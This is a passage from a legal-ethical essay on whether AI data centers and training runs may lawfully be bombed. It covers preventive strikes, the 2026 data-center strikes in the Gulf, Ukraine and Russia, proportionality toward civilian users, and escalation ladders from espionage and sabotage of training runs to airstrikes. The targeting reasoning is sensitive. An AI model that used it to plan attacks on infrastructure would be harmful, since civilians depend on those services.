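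Suppose, with invented figures, that the training has an 80 percent chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, there is a 60 percent chance that the army will adopt the model, and if the army adopts it, a 50 percent chance that it will use the model in this war. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 percent. A commander might reasonably plan for that possibility, but could not reasonably conclude that it *will* happen. Even 24 percent may be too generous to the attacker, because the purpose criterion concerns the future use of the hall, and the army might run the finished model somewhere else.

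Finally, suppose the hall trained a model that the army now runs in another city. Klonowska and Schmitt say expressly that past training isn't enough to make the hall a target. The company has already copied the weights, so destroying the hall would not take the model away from the army. The hall would be a target again if it were updating the military version, or if the army had definite plans to train the next one there. Otherwise, bombing it would punish the company for work already done.

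### A strike on a civilian training run

A preventive strike on a company that is still training a general model would target the fourth kind of hall, usually in peacetime. If Zwanenburg is right that the law of armed conflict applies from the first attack, the attacker must already be able to show that the hall is a military objective. No army is using the hall, so whether it qualifies again depends on its purpose.

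A government that fears domination by a rival needs evidence that the rival's armed forces will use a particular data center, such as an order to build weapons with it, before treating it as a military objective. Even good reason to think that superintelligence would make the rival vastly more powerful is not enough, because the rival might use it to develop medicines, increase economic growth or win diplomatic contests. Preventing any of those is not a military advantage, and frightening the rival into signing a treaty is a political advantage rather than a military one.

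The case for treating a data center as a military objective is even weaker if the fear is that nobody will be able to control the model. The company and its government do not intend the disaster, so they have not given the data center a military purpose. Like a civilian laboratory that might accidentally release a deadly virus, it could be extremely dangerous without being a military objective.

The attacker can't avoid this difficulty simply by claiming self-defense. The Lieber Institute's *Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Targeting* cites academic writing and an opinion of the International Court of Justice for the view that an attack on something other than a military objective also breaches the law of self-defense. An unlawful choice of target could therefore undermine the attacker's claim to a right to use force.

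### The case from purpose

The best legal argument for such a strike starts from the purpose criterion, which exists so that an army does not have to wait until the enemy has put a building to military use. Alcala and Nasu argue that states have long treated some civilian infrastructure as a legitimate target because of its design or military potential. They conclude that data centers may qualify even when no armed force is using them. A contract for military use of the equipment or, in some cases, the presence of specialized machines with exceptional processing power can be enough to show what the enemy intends. They cite El Capitan, an American supercomputer used to simulate nuclear weapons, as an example of what such power can do.

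A defender of preventive strikes could also apply the "last window" argument to data centers, since training may be the only time when bombing one would work. Before training there is no model to stop, and afterward the company can copy the weights to any number of places. If the attacker has to wait until the army is running the model, destroying the data center where the company trained it will achieve nothing.

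The defender also has a precedent. Eritrea was still building the Hirgigo power station when Ethiopia bombed it in May 2000. A majority of the Claims Commission nevertheless found that the station was a military objective by purpose, because Eritrea intended it to supply an area that included a major port and naval facility at Massawa. The defender can argue that if a state may bomb a power station before it has supplied the navy, it may also bomb a data hall before the army has received the model.

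This argument is persuasive for some data center halls. Suppose that, during a war, a government orders a company to train a model for choosing bombing targets and reserves a hall for the work. The enemy could lawfully attack that hall before the first training run starts. A state-run project to build superintelligence for the armed forces would be open to attack on similar grounds, so a government that nationalized its AI companies would make their data centers easier to attack lawfully.

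The precedent is much weaker for an ordinary commercial training run. A power station next to a naval port will almost inevitably supply the port, whereas a general model may have a billion users and no settled military role. Gill and colleagues discuss a closer comparison from the Falklands War of 1982, when a British order allowed the government to requisition merchant ships. They argue that this general power did not make every merchant ship a military objective, because an enemy first had to be able to tell which ships the government was going to take. By the same reasoning, a law that let a government take over any data center in an emergency would not make every data center a target.

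The disagreement about contracts may also be smaller than it looks. Alcala and Nasu discuss a contract to use particular equipment, while Klonowska and Schmitt reject relying on a company's general relationship with the armed forces. A signed plan to run military programs in Hall 3 could be good evidence about the use of Hall 3 on either view. A $200 million contract with the company that rents the hall would be very weak evidence of what happens there.

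The last-window argument does not help the attacker meet the second condition either. Even if only an early strike could work, it might still fail. Alcala and Nasu accept that even very valuable machines may not qualify if the enemy has several alternatives. A company that saves copies of its partly trained model can resume training on other chips. The hall remains a civilian object unless the attacker can show that its loss would deprive the enemy's armed forces of something they were going to use and could not readily replace.

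## The strikes on data centers in 2026

Until 2026, lawyers had few real attacks on data centers to test these rules against. That March, Iran became the first state known to have deliberately attacked commercial data centers in a war. Russia and Ukraine did the same in the autumn, and American or Israeli forces apparently hit some in Tehran. All of these strikes took place in wars already under way, and the attackers gave reasons related to those wars, not to the dangers of advanced AI. Even so, the strikes are the best evidence of how governments choose such targets and who is harmed when they hit them.

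### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring countries. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain the same morning, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense institute. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting ruined more equipment.

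Iran said it wanted to identify the centers' role in supporting its enemies. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these sites, and suggests three other possible aims. The strikes might scare technology companies away from the Gulf states, which have spent heavily to attract them. They might happen to interrupt military operations. They would also disrupt daily life and so make ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Only an effect on military operations could count as a military advantage, and Iran had little reason to expect one.

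Iran had some reason to suspect military use of the data centers. Buzatu notes that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces identify, locate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. According to RUSI, Amazon hosts Maven, a military AI system built by Palantir. But Amazon could run Maven in many places, and no public evidence shows that any army was using the three damaged sites.

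The losses to civilians are better documented. People in the Emirates couldn't use banking and food-delivery apps. SMEX lists the taxi and delivery platform Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the business software company Snowflake among those affected. The Emirati sites were still not working normally on March 11. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept only at two of the damaged facilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had recovered by using backups or copying data that was still accessible.

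Klonowska and Schmitt, writing for Just Security, are certain that the law of armed conflict applied, because Iran's bombardment had started a conflict with both the Emirates and Bahrain. They say the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects if no army was using the sites and none was almost certain to use them later. They give no final verdict because they don't know how the sites were used or what Iran knew. Moffet and Travers consider the Iranian attacks likely war crimes.

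The public evidence suggests that the strikes were unlawful, because an army that attacks a building to find out what it is for effectively admits that it doubts whether the building is a target. Convicting anyone of a war crime would be harder, because a court would need to know what the commanders who ordered the strikes believed, and a remark on state television is weak evidence of that.

### Iran's list of technology companies

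On March 11, Tasnim, a news agency close to the Iranian government, published a list of about 30 sites across the region that it called "enemy technology infrastructure". The sites had links to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. According to a Euronews report cited by SMEX, most were listed because they helped develop AI or coordinated cloud services across the Middle East. Tasnim justified the list by saying that the war was becoming an "infrastructure war" and that Iran's legitimate targets were expanding with it.

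On March 31, Iranian state media announced that Iran would target American companies, this time also naming Apple, Meta, Intel, HP, Cisco and Dell, according to an analysis published by Georgia Tech. A drone reportedly struck an Amazon data center in Bahrain the next day. On April 2, state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai.

Tasnim's list included offices as well as data centers, so it threatened the people who work in them. Even if Oracle's cloud helps the Pentagon, an office where Oracle's staff sell accounting software is not a military objective. The March 31 threat was even broader, naming whole companies, some of which make phones or office printers. It treated companies rather than buildings as targets, the same flaw Khachatryan found in Ukraine's campaign against Wildberries.

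Threats can also have effects without an attack. Iran threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles, and the project is now reportedly under review. The British operator Pure DC paused all its investments in the region after one of its facilities in the UAE was damaged. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

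### Data centers in Tehran

Much less is known about the strikes on Iran's own data centers. SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Georgia Tech cites a report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah on March 11, the date of Tasnim's list.

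A building that the Revolutionary Guard used for its operations would probably be a military objective. State ownership of a bank does not make its data center a military objective, but the data center could become one if the armed forces ran military programs there. Moffet and Travers think there is too little information to judge these strikes. The attackers' choice of targets is also hard to judge, because an unexplained strike on a bank might or might not have had a good military reason.

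### Ukraine in September

Russia began hitting data centers and other digital infrastructure in Ukraine in mid-September. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, counts at least six damaged data centers, including sites run by MiroHost, Parkovy and Utels. Russian forces also hit infrastructure owned by the telecommunications companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. Ukrainian officials said a strike on September 23 disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

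The next strikes had different effects. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes a September 25 attack on a Kyiv office building that houses a Datagroup data center. The company said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day, a strike on another office building shut down a Cosmonova data center, and several television channels went off the air. Backups like Datagroup's protect customers, but they may also keep any military work running.

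Moscow says the data centers supported Ukraine's armed forces. Its defense ministry repeated this after further strikes in October, according to *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is the right kind of reason for the strikes, but it would have to be true of each of the six.

The claim is plausible, since Delta, the system Ukraine's army uses to manage the battlefield, runs on a public cloud, according to RUSI. However, *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a university research group on digital security, points out that Ukraine moved its critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022. A data center in a Kyiv office block may therefore hold little that the army needs. But local telecommunications sites might still carry military messages even if the important databases are abroad.

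Russia described the strikes as a "mandatory digital detox," which suggests that they were meant to deprive people of the internet, and that is not a military advantage. The mocking phrase doesn't prove that a target was civilian, but it makes the official explanation harder to believe.

### Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine responded in October by attacking Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine as well as taxis, deliveries, payments and a large cloud business. On the night of October 7, drones set fire to a Yandex data center in Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, and the company shut it down. A strike on October 9 damaged a second data center, in the Kaluga region, and a third strike over the following weekend shut down one in Vladimir. The three sites are half of Yandex's data centers in Russia and have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly 6 percent of what OpenAI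 had at the end of 2025.

In the week after Yandex was attacked, drones hit a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as still under construction. By October 23 they had also hit a server farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Experts told Euronews that repairs could take months or years.

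Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. The company hasn't disclosed how many of them lost service, but Antoniuk reports that the failures spread well beyond its own products:

- Users had trouble reading email, booking taxis, ordering food and paying through Yandex Pay.
- The Alice voice assistant and connected household devices stopped working in some homes.
- Retailers, internet providers, an online psychotherapy service and the Russian part of TikTok were among the outside businesses affected.

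DIESL adds airport websites and the blood-sugar monitors that people with diabetes use. Some of those affected may not have been Russian, since DIESL's data suggest that organizations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova use Yandex's email and domain-name services. The Russian state may have been less exposed than its citizens, because only about 5 percent of Russian public-sector web domains appear to depend directly on Yandex.

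Yandex said the Kaluga strike injured no employees. On October 10 it changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes, so a small shop whose website disappeared may have to bear the loss itself.

### Responding in kind

President Zelensky said the strikes were retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's data centers, telling reporters that "we always respond in kind." He also suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, a claim others soon disputed.

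Russia's attacks on Ukrainian civilian objects do not make Russian civilian objects lawful targets. Additional Protocol I, which binds both countries, expressly forbids reprisals against civilian objects, and Schmitt applied that rule to the war in an article for Just Security in July. But a desire to retaliate does not make an otherwise lawful attack unlawful. If the Russian army was using the Vladimir site to plan operations, Ukraine could lawfully attack it, provided it respected the other rules. Zelensky did not say in his explanation that the army was doing so.

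Ukraine had defended its strikes on Wildberries in a similarly general way over the summer. According to the Lieber Institute, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, spoke of disrupting the "illusion of a comfortable peacetime." Many Ukrainians will see some justice in that, since Russians could order groceries online while missiles fell on Kyiv, but the people ordering groceries are still civilians.

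*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) compares Russia's and Ukraine's justifications for their strikes. According to ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, Milanovic and Schmitt conclude that Ukraine's strikes may violate the law of armed conflict because Ukraine has not shown that the sites had a military use. The outlet has an interest in promoting this criticism of Ukraine, but Russia must meet the same standard for each building it strikes.

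The law requires armies to have evidence before they attack, but not to publish it afterward, and they have good reasons to keep intelligence secret. Outsiders can therefore say only that neither government has made a convincing public case. Russia has given the better kind of reason but little evidence for it. The reason Ukraine has openly given would not be enough even if everyone accepted it.

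### What the strikes did to AI

Two of the Yandex sites reportedly house the company's three supercomputers for training AI models. Sasovo has two of them, and Vladimir has the third, Galushkin, which is one of the most powerful in Russia. Yandex has not said whether the drones damaged the supercomputers. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will find hard to replace because of restrictions on what it can buy.

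*Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL, says the October strikes appeared to be aimed partly at Russia's hopes of developing its own AI. One person quoted in Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) thought the strikes had succeeded. The Council on Foreign Relations expects minimal effects on the global race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, but agrees that the strikes will probably set Russia back further. Both judgments can be right, but neither is based on an inspection of the machines.

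Even if Ukraine meant to slow Russian AI, that aim would not by itself make the targets lawful. Ukraine also could not destroy the training machines without affecting other users, because at least two of the Yandex sites did both AI training and other work. A strike on a supercomputer in Sasovo could also disconnect a pharmacist in Moscow whose only link to AI was renting space in the same building.

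The Sberbank site most resembles the target of a preventive strike. If it was still under construction, the strike interrupted no working service, which counts in the attacker's favor. But to justify the strike, Ukraine would have to rely on what Russia intended to do with the site, and a bank's data center has no connection to the fighting as obvious as the Hirgigo power station's link to a naval port.

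During the Gulf war, American forces reportedly used Claude in their airstrikes on Iran. Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an Amazon data center in Indiana. The Intercept asked Ioannis Kalpouzos, a scholar of international law, whether that made the building equivalent to a bomb factory. Like Klonowska and Schmitt, he answered that past training would not make it a target, but that it could be one if it was currently being used to improve features that the military uses in operations, such as object recognition.

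Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they struck data centers. A government considering a preventive strike on a foreign AI project would have to justify starting a war, and its own data centers would then be exposed to attack. They are as large and immobile as its rival's, and some of its armed forces' computing may be in neutral countries, which UNIDIR warns could tempt an enemy to strike far from the fighting. Ukraine hit Yandex two weeks after the September 23 strike on Kyiv, and on October 11 Russia announced that it had struck Ukrainian data centers again.

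## Weighing the harm to a data center's civilian users

If an army runs some of its programs in a commercial data center, the building may qualify as a military objective. Even then, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage, so the legality of an attack can depend on which harms count. Lawyers agree that harm to technicians inside the building and people living nearby counts, but they disagree about damage to civilian servers in the same building, loss of the data on them and interruption of the services they run.

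### Civilian servers inside the target

Klonowska and Schmitt, writing for Just Security, describe two positions. Under the one they attribute to the United States and Israel, an attacker must weigh injuries to civilians and damage to other buildings. If it can't hit only part of the target building, however, it need not weigh the loss of civilian servers inside, because they count as part of the target. Israel applied this view to the Jalaa building in Gaza, which housed media offices, after striking it in 2021. Mark Lattimer explains in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) that Israel held that Hamas's use of part of the building made all of it a military objective, and so did not weigh the damage to the civilian offices.

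The International Committee of the Red Cross is the most prominent defender of the other position. It holds that an attacker must also weigh the harm to the civilian part of the building, including any servers the attacker can identify as serving only civilians, and must take feasible precautions to spare them.

The American and Israeli view fits the wording of the rule, which protects "civilian objects," because a building that is a military objective is not a civilian object. But *Limiting Attacks on Dual-Use Facilities Performing Indispensable Civilian Functions* (Shue and Wippman 2002) shows that this reading can produce odd results. It compares two countries, Able and Baker. Able has two power plants side by side, one serving only the army and the other only civilians. An attacker may bomb the army's plant but has to count damage to the civilian plant as incidental harm. Baker has a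 single plant that serves both. If the civilian half of a shared plant doesn't count, the attacker can leave its loss out of the weighing, even though Baker's civilians lose as much electricity as Able's.

Likewise, damage to a bank's servers would count if they were in a separate data hall next to the army's, but not if they were in the same hall.

Shue and Wippman add that governments seem uncomfortable ignoring civilian uses. In 1991 the coalition fighting Iraq chose to bomb switching stations rather than generating stations so that Iraq could repair its power system after the war. This is only modest evidence about the law, since American planners do not appear to have thought the law required such restraint.

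### Lost data and lost services

Lawyers also dispute whether data is an object. If it isn't, an attacker has to consider the civilian servers it destroys, at least on the Red Cross view, but not the records on them. The Tallinn Manual, an academic guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that most of its experts did not count data as an object because it is intangible. Critics reply that this leaves tax records and bank accounts unprotected, although deleting them could bring a government or a business to a halt. However, intelligence agencies routinely alter or delete data in other countries, and many of those operations would become unlawful if all data counted as an object. Lawyers agree more about medical data, which shares the special protection the law gives to hospitals.

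The disagreement about lost services is narrower because, according to Just Security, both the American and Israeli view and the Red Cross view require an attacker to count indirect deaths, injuries and physical damage. If a strike interrupts medical care and patients die, their deaths count even if the hospital is far away. The wording of the rule supports this, since it requires the military advantage to be direct but does not require the harm to be. Schmitt considers it beyond dispute that an attacker must consider more than the immediate effects of the explosion.

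Lawyers also agree that an attacker need not count mere inconvenience to civilians. If a person in Dubai can't reach her bank account, that counts only if the lack of money leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. The law is unsettled on whether an attacker must count a serious loss of function that injures nobody, such as thousands of businesses being unable to work for a month.

Much of the harm from losing a data center would be illness rather than wounds. Chatham House (2018), the British policy institute, holds that "injury" includes disease and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm. Experts at a 2016 meeting reported by the ICRC disagreed about both. One thought it absurd to count damage to a sewer pipe but not the illness of children whose kindergarten the sewage floods. A few others thought that injury meant only violent physical trauma, so an attacker would count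 the risk that the children might die but not the illness itself. Similarly, if a person with diabetes fell seriously ill because her blood-sugar monitor went offline, the attacker would count only the risk of her death. The experts agreed that ordinary stress and fear don't count but disagreed about serious conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder.

An attacker has to weigh only the harm it could reasonably foresee its attack causing. Outsiders seldom know which services a data center hosts, so this limit could reward ignorance. An attacker that doesn't know a hospital depends on the building might leave the hospital's patients out of its assessment. But anyone who bombs a large commercial data center can foresee that some of its customers probably provide essential services, even without knowing which ones. The duty to take precautions also requires the attacker to find out what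 it feasibly can.

### Attacks on electricity grids

Electricity grids are the closest older parallel to data centers, because the same power lines supply barracks and hospitals. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin write in *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (2025) that most accounts of modern attacks on dual-use objects start with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's power system. Such attacks were valued in American doctrine as a way to cripple an enemy's air defenses, communications and weapons production.

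The bombing also stopped Iraq's water-purification and sewage plants. Vaccines spoiled without refrigeration, and hospitals had to treat the sick and wounded on erratic generator power. Shue and Wippman cite an estimate by J. W. Crawford, an American naval officer and law professor, that the loss of electricity caused more than 70,000 civilian deaths. He wrote that the destruction of infrastructure killed 30 times as many civilians in Baghdad as the war's direct effects.

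Hays Parks, the army lawyer who thought some weapons scientists were lawful targets, pointed out that United Nations sanctions continued after the war and that Saddam Hussein gave repairs a low priority while using his people's suffering to turn opinion against the sanctions. The bombing was therefore not the only cause of the deaths. But proportionality depends on what the planners should have expected. They could have expected people to fall ill without clean water, even if they could not have foreseen how long the repairs would take.

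In Serbia in 1999, NATO attacked the power grid with both ordinary bombs and bombs that scattered carbon filaments, which were meant to interrupt power only temporarily. By early May the strikes had cut power to about 70 percent of Serbia and disrupted water supplies and hospitals, according to Sedlák and Turaj (2026), in *The Legal Limits of Urban Infrastructure Bombardment*. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not find enough basis for a criminal investigation. It noted that transformer stations NATO struck on April 23 had supplied the air-defense network, but also that only a correspondingly significant military advantage could justify grave harm to civilians. The committee was considering whether individuals might be criminally responsible, so its finding does not show that every strike was proportionate.

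The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for three senior Russian military officials and a defense minister over attacks on Ukraine's power grid. According to the Lieber Institute, they are accused of directing attacks against civilian objects and of causing excessive incidental harm. Hathaway and colleagues cite a study that identified 223 Russian strikes on Ukrainian power infrastructure in the seven months from October 2022. The attacks left millions of people without electricity, water or heat in winter.

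A warrant is not a conviction, but the charge of excessive harm could succeed even if every power station involved was a military objective. So President Putin's statement after a strike in 2024 that such attacks affect Ukraine's arms industry would not fully answer the charge.

### A stricter test for essential services

Shue and Wippman doubt that ordinary proportionality can prevent such campaigns. Military advantage and civilian suffering have no common unit, so a commander who wants to attack can usually judge that the advantage is greater. They cite a study of the Gulf War which found that the coalition always judged the advantage greater, provided it had not targeted civilians directly and had taken care in choosing and attacking the target.

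One proposal is that attackers count the long-term harm to civilians, including the combined harm from a series of strikes. Bombing one power station may barely affect an army that can draw power from others. An attacker may justify the strike as part of a campaign against many stations, but then it should also count the harm to civilians from the whole campaign. Sedlák and Turaj are stricter about military advantage. They say each strike must offer its own concrete advantage, and commanders must consider how earlier damage will make the next strike more harmful.

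For facilities that civilians need to survive, Shue and Wippman would also require the military advantage to be compelling, not just concrete and direct. Additional Protocol I already protects objects indispensable to survival, such as drinking-water installations, but mainly from attacks whose specific purpose is to deny them to civilians. An army that cuts power to disable a radar does not have that purpose, even if it knows the water pumps will stop. The Protocol also forbids attacks on such objects that would leave people so short of food or water that they starve or have to move.

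Critics could say that this proposal would protect the enemy's army and might prolong the war. Shue and Wippman reply that it would still allow some attacks on power stations. In other cases, the attacker could hit the radar itself or interrupt the power briefly. They note that even Charles Dunlap, an American air force colonel who wanted to bomb more civilian property, would have spared what civilians need to survive.

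Few data centers would meet this description. One that runs a city's water system might, and so might one that hospitals need to perform surgery. A data center for a social network would not, however many people use it.

### How a data center differs from a power station

A data center's customers can back up their data and restart their services somewhere else, which isn't possible with electricity. Backups therefore reduce the harm an attack does to civilians, but they also reduce what the attacker gains if an army has them. Customers without backups may be worse off than people in a blackout, because power returns once engineers repair the grid, while a clinic's records may be lost forever.

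Military and civilian computing are also easier to separate than the power supplies of hospitals and weapons factories. A state at war must take feasible steps to protect civilians under its control from enemy attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest in Just Security that an army that has to share data centers could at least avoid those that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

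A national grid mainly serves one country, whereas data and work can easily cross borders in the cloud, as UNIDIR points out. The rule of proportionality protects civilians of every nationality, so a patient in a neutral country counts as much as one in the country under attack. The attacker may be even less aware that the foreign patient depends on the data center.

Pollution is another possible harm. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17, 2026, and notes that data centers are often in populated areas. Little is known about what pollutants neighbors might breathe or drink after a fire caused by an attack. If the pollution makes them ill, it again raises the question of whether illness counts.

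### A mixed site

This example and its figures are invented. Two countries are at war, and one army uses 10 percent of the computing in a large commercial data center to find targets in drone footage. An AI company uses 30 percent to train a general model for the public. The other 60 percent runs civilian services, including patient records and drug orders for a network of hospitals.

Any attack would burn the whole building. The enemy expects an attack to kill 6 technicians and neighbors. If the hospitals have no backups, it also expects 40 patients to die before service returns. We assume for simplicity that the hospitals' backups would prevent all the patient deaths. The army would lose its program for three weeks without backups of its own, but for only an hour with them.

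| Who has backups | Army loses its program for | Expected civilian deaths | American and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Three weeks | 46 | Depends on how much the program matters in those weeks | The same, but harder to justify |
| Hospitals only | Three weeks | 6 | Probably lawful if the program is important | Probably lawful, unless the other civilian losses are very large |
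| Army only | One hour | 46 | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Army and hospitals | One hour | 6 | Probably unlawful | Unlawful, more clearly |

The harm from disabling a data center depends more on what civilians use it for than on their share of its computing. A civilian share of 60 percent does not by itself make the harm excessive, because most of it may serve online shops. Hospitals might use only 1 percent of the computing and still account for most of the deaths.

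Whether the hospitals have backups also affects the result more than the choice between the two legal views, because patients' deaths count under both. The views differ most when nobody is likely to die. Suppose the hospitals have backups and the attacker can strike when the building and its surroundings are empty. There may then be almost nothing to weigh under the American and Israeli view, but under the Red Cross view the attacker must still weigh the loss of the civilian servers, which could be most of the machines in the building.

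Shue and Wippman reported in 2002 that American planners gave little weight to indirect harm. A planner who ignored indirect harm completely would leave out the 40 patients and treat the first row the same as the second.

The two rows in which the army has backups are based on the assumption that backups reduce the military advantage of an attack, which lawyers dispute. If UNIDIR is right that the attacker should disregard backups, the results would be the same as if the army had none. The building might not even be a military objective on the view that Alcala and Nasu defend for the Lieber Institute.

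The enemy may not know whether the hospitals have backups. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they do, it should expect 20 deaths among patients (0.5 × 40) and 26 in total. If the hospitals switch to a second data center after the attack, bombing that one too could kill the patients whom the backup saved.

A government that fears advanced AI may care more about the 30 percent used for training than about the army's 10 percent. But stopping the training of a general model is not ordinarily a military advantage, so the government can't count it as outweighing the patients' deaths. On the Red Cross view, damage to the training chips is part of the civilian harm.

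### What the attacker intends

The doctrine of double effect also requires proportionality, but the first test is whether the attacker intends the harm, either as a goal or as a means to one. Shue and Wippman see a similar idea in the law, because the "object of attack" is what the attacker intends to destroy or damage.

One way to tell whether an attacker intends a harm is to ask whether the plan would fail without it. If the hospitals turned out to have backups, a commander who only wanted to stop the army's program would be glad, but one who hoped that desperate civilians would make their government surrender would be disappointed. By this test, the attacks on Iraq's grid look partly wrong even if they had important military benefits. Shue and Wippman quote a RAND study which found that planners to some degree intended civilians to go without electricity so that the government would give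 in.

Lattimer reports for the Lieber Institute that the International Criminal Court can find an attack unlawful even if attacking civilians was not its main aim and it also hit a military objective. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that judges may infer from some apparently disproportionate attacks that civilians were the real target. A commander who burned down the hospitals' data center to interrupt an army's program for an hour would invite that inference.

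The same test applies to the government that fears AI. If it would cancel the attack once it learned that the company had moved its AI training elsewhere, the army's program was not its real reason for attacking. It may not intend to harm the patients, but it does intend to destroy civilian computing, so it cannot call that loss a side effect.

Shue wondered in *Commentary* whether discrimination and proportionality are as separate for dual-purpose targets as for other targets. Shared computing shows why they might not be. An attacker who bombs a tank factory can say that he was aiming at the factory and not at the houses beside it, but if the army and the hospitals use the same servers, an attacker who bombs them can say only that he was aiming at their military use.

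### Whether users have a claim to the service

A patient who dies because an attack shut down her hospital's systems suffers the same harm as someone killed by the explosion, and had the same right to live. But most users would lose something less important, which they may have had no right to keep. For example, a shopkeeper doesn't own the search engine that brings her customers, and the company that runs it could close it. She may therefore seem to have no complaint if an enemy destroys it.

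Even if the company is entitled to stop serving its users, it doesn't follow that an enemy may cut them off by attacking the data center. Your neighbor may be entitled to stop letting you drink from her well, but a stranger still has no right to poison it. McMahan also justified taking the battery that powered the villain's respirator by appealing to the villain's responsibility for a threat, and the patients in the hospital network have no such responsibility.

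Dependence on a service seems to give people a claim against outsiders who would destroy it, but the strength of that claim varies greatly. A patient whose hospital relies on the data center has a claim close to the ordinary claim not to be killed. Someone who couldn't order a taxi has a much weaker claim, which a modest military advantage might outweigh. A claim may also be weaker if the user could easily have made other arrangements, as with a company that decided not to pay for backups. Patients rarely choose their hospital's software, so this doesn't weaken their claims.

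The attacker may answer that the army is to blame for putting its program in a building that hospitals depend on. Shue and Wippman report that the United States refused to ratify Additional Protocol I partly because it thought the treaty made attackers too responsible for such harm. If the army could have used another building, it shares the blame for the deaths. But the patients did not decide where the army put its program, and being endangered by their government does not make their lives worth less.

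If voters and taxpayers can be liable to some of the effects of sanctions, as McMahan thinks, some users might also be liable to lose a shopping app for a week. This argument would not apply to children, or to people in neutral countries who use the same provider. It is also hard to apply to a preventive strike on an AI project, because the users' country has not started a war, and the users have probably never had a say in what the AI company sharing their servers is training.

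## The targets named in proposals for striking AI projects, and less harmful means

Most strategists who discuss coercing AI projects name machines, not people, as the targets. They give much less attention to who else depends on those machines.

### The steps from espionage to bombing

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents its deterrence regime, MAIM, as a ladder of increasingly severe steps. The first is espionage. The second is covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights or spoiling a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The third is open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and the fourth is physical attacks on the same targets. The last is a large-scale attack on many data centers, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

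The paper calls physical attacks on data centers "likely unnecessary" and recommends that states improve their cyberattacks so they can avoid physical ones. Its chapter on deterrence mentions AI companies' employees only as people to spy on or pressure into sabotage.

The chapter suggests two measures that would protect civilians. States should put large AI data centers in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that merely run consumer services. An AI inspector might one day examine a site's code and report only whether the site was creating a destabilizing model, without revealing secrets.

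Building data centers in remote areas would protect the neighbors, but not a hospital 500 miles away that keeps its records on the servers. Inspections would protect the hospital better, provided each site did only one kind of work. If an inspector found a dangerous training run and a hospital's records in the same building, a government considering an attack would still have to decide how to handle the risk to the hospital.

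The last step, threatening non-AI assets, is the hardest to defend. The paper doesn't specify which assets a state might threaten. A naval base would at least be a military objective in wartime. But threatening a stock exchange to make the rival abandon an AI project would resemble flattening the taxi driver's tires in Nagel's example, because the danger doesn't come from the stock exchange.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists actions China might take to stop American AI development, without recommending them. The list combines the paper's ideas with his own and includes repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers. Delaney ranks assassination as less severe than missile strikes on data centers, and two kinds of nuclear attack as the most severe.

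That order makes sense as a ranking of how likely each action is to start a major war, but the principle of discrimination gives a different one. An assassin deliberately kills a civilian, whereas a missile strike might be aimed at a military objective, even if it kills more people. The most extreme item, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the country, fails any test of discrimination because the attacker can't confine the damage to AI.

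### Yudkowsky's rogue data center

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone. In a March 2023 TIME article, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, states would track all the specialized chips sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was assembling a large cluster of these chips, states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

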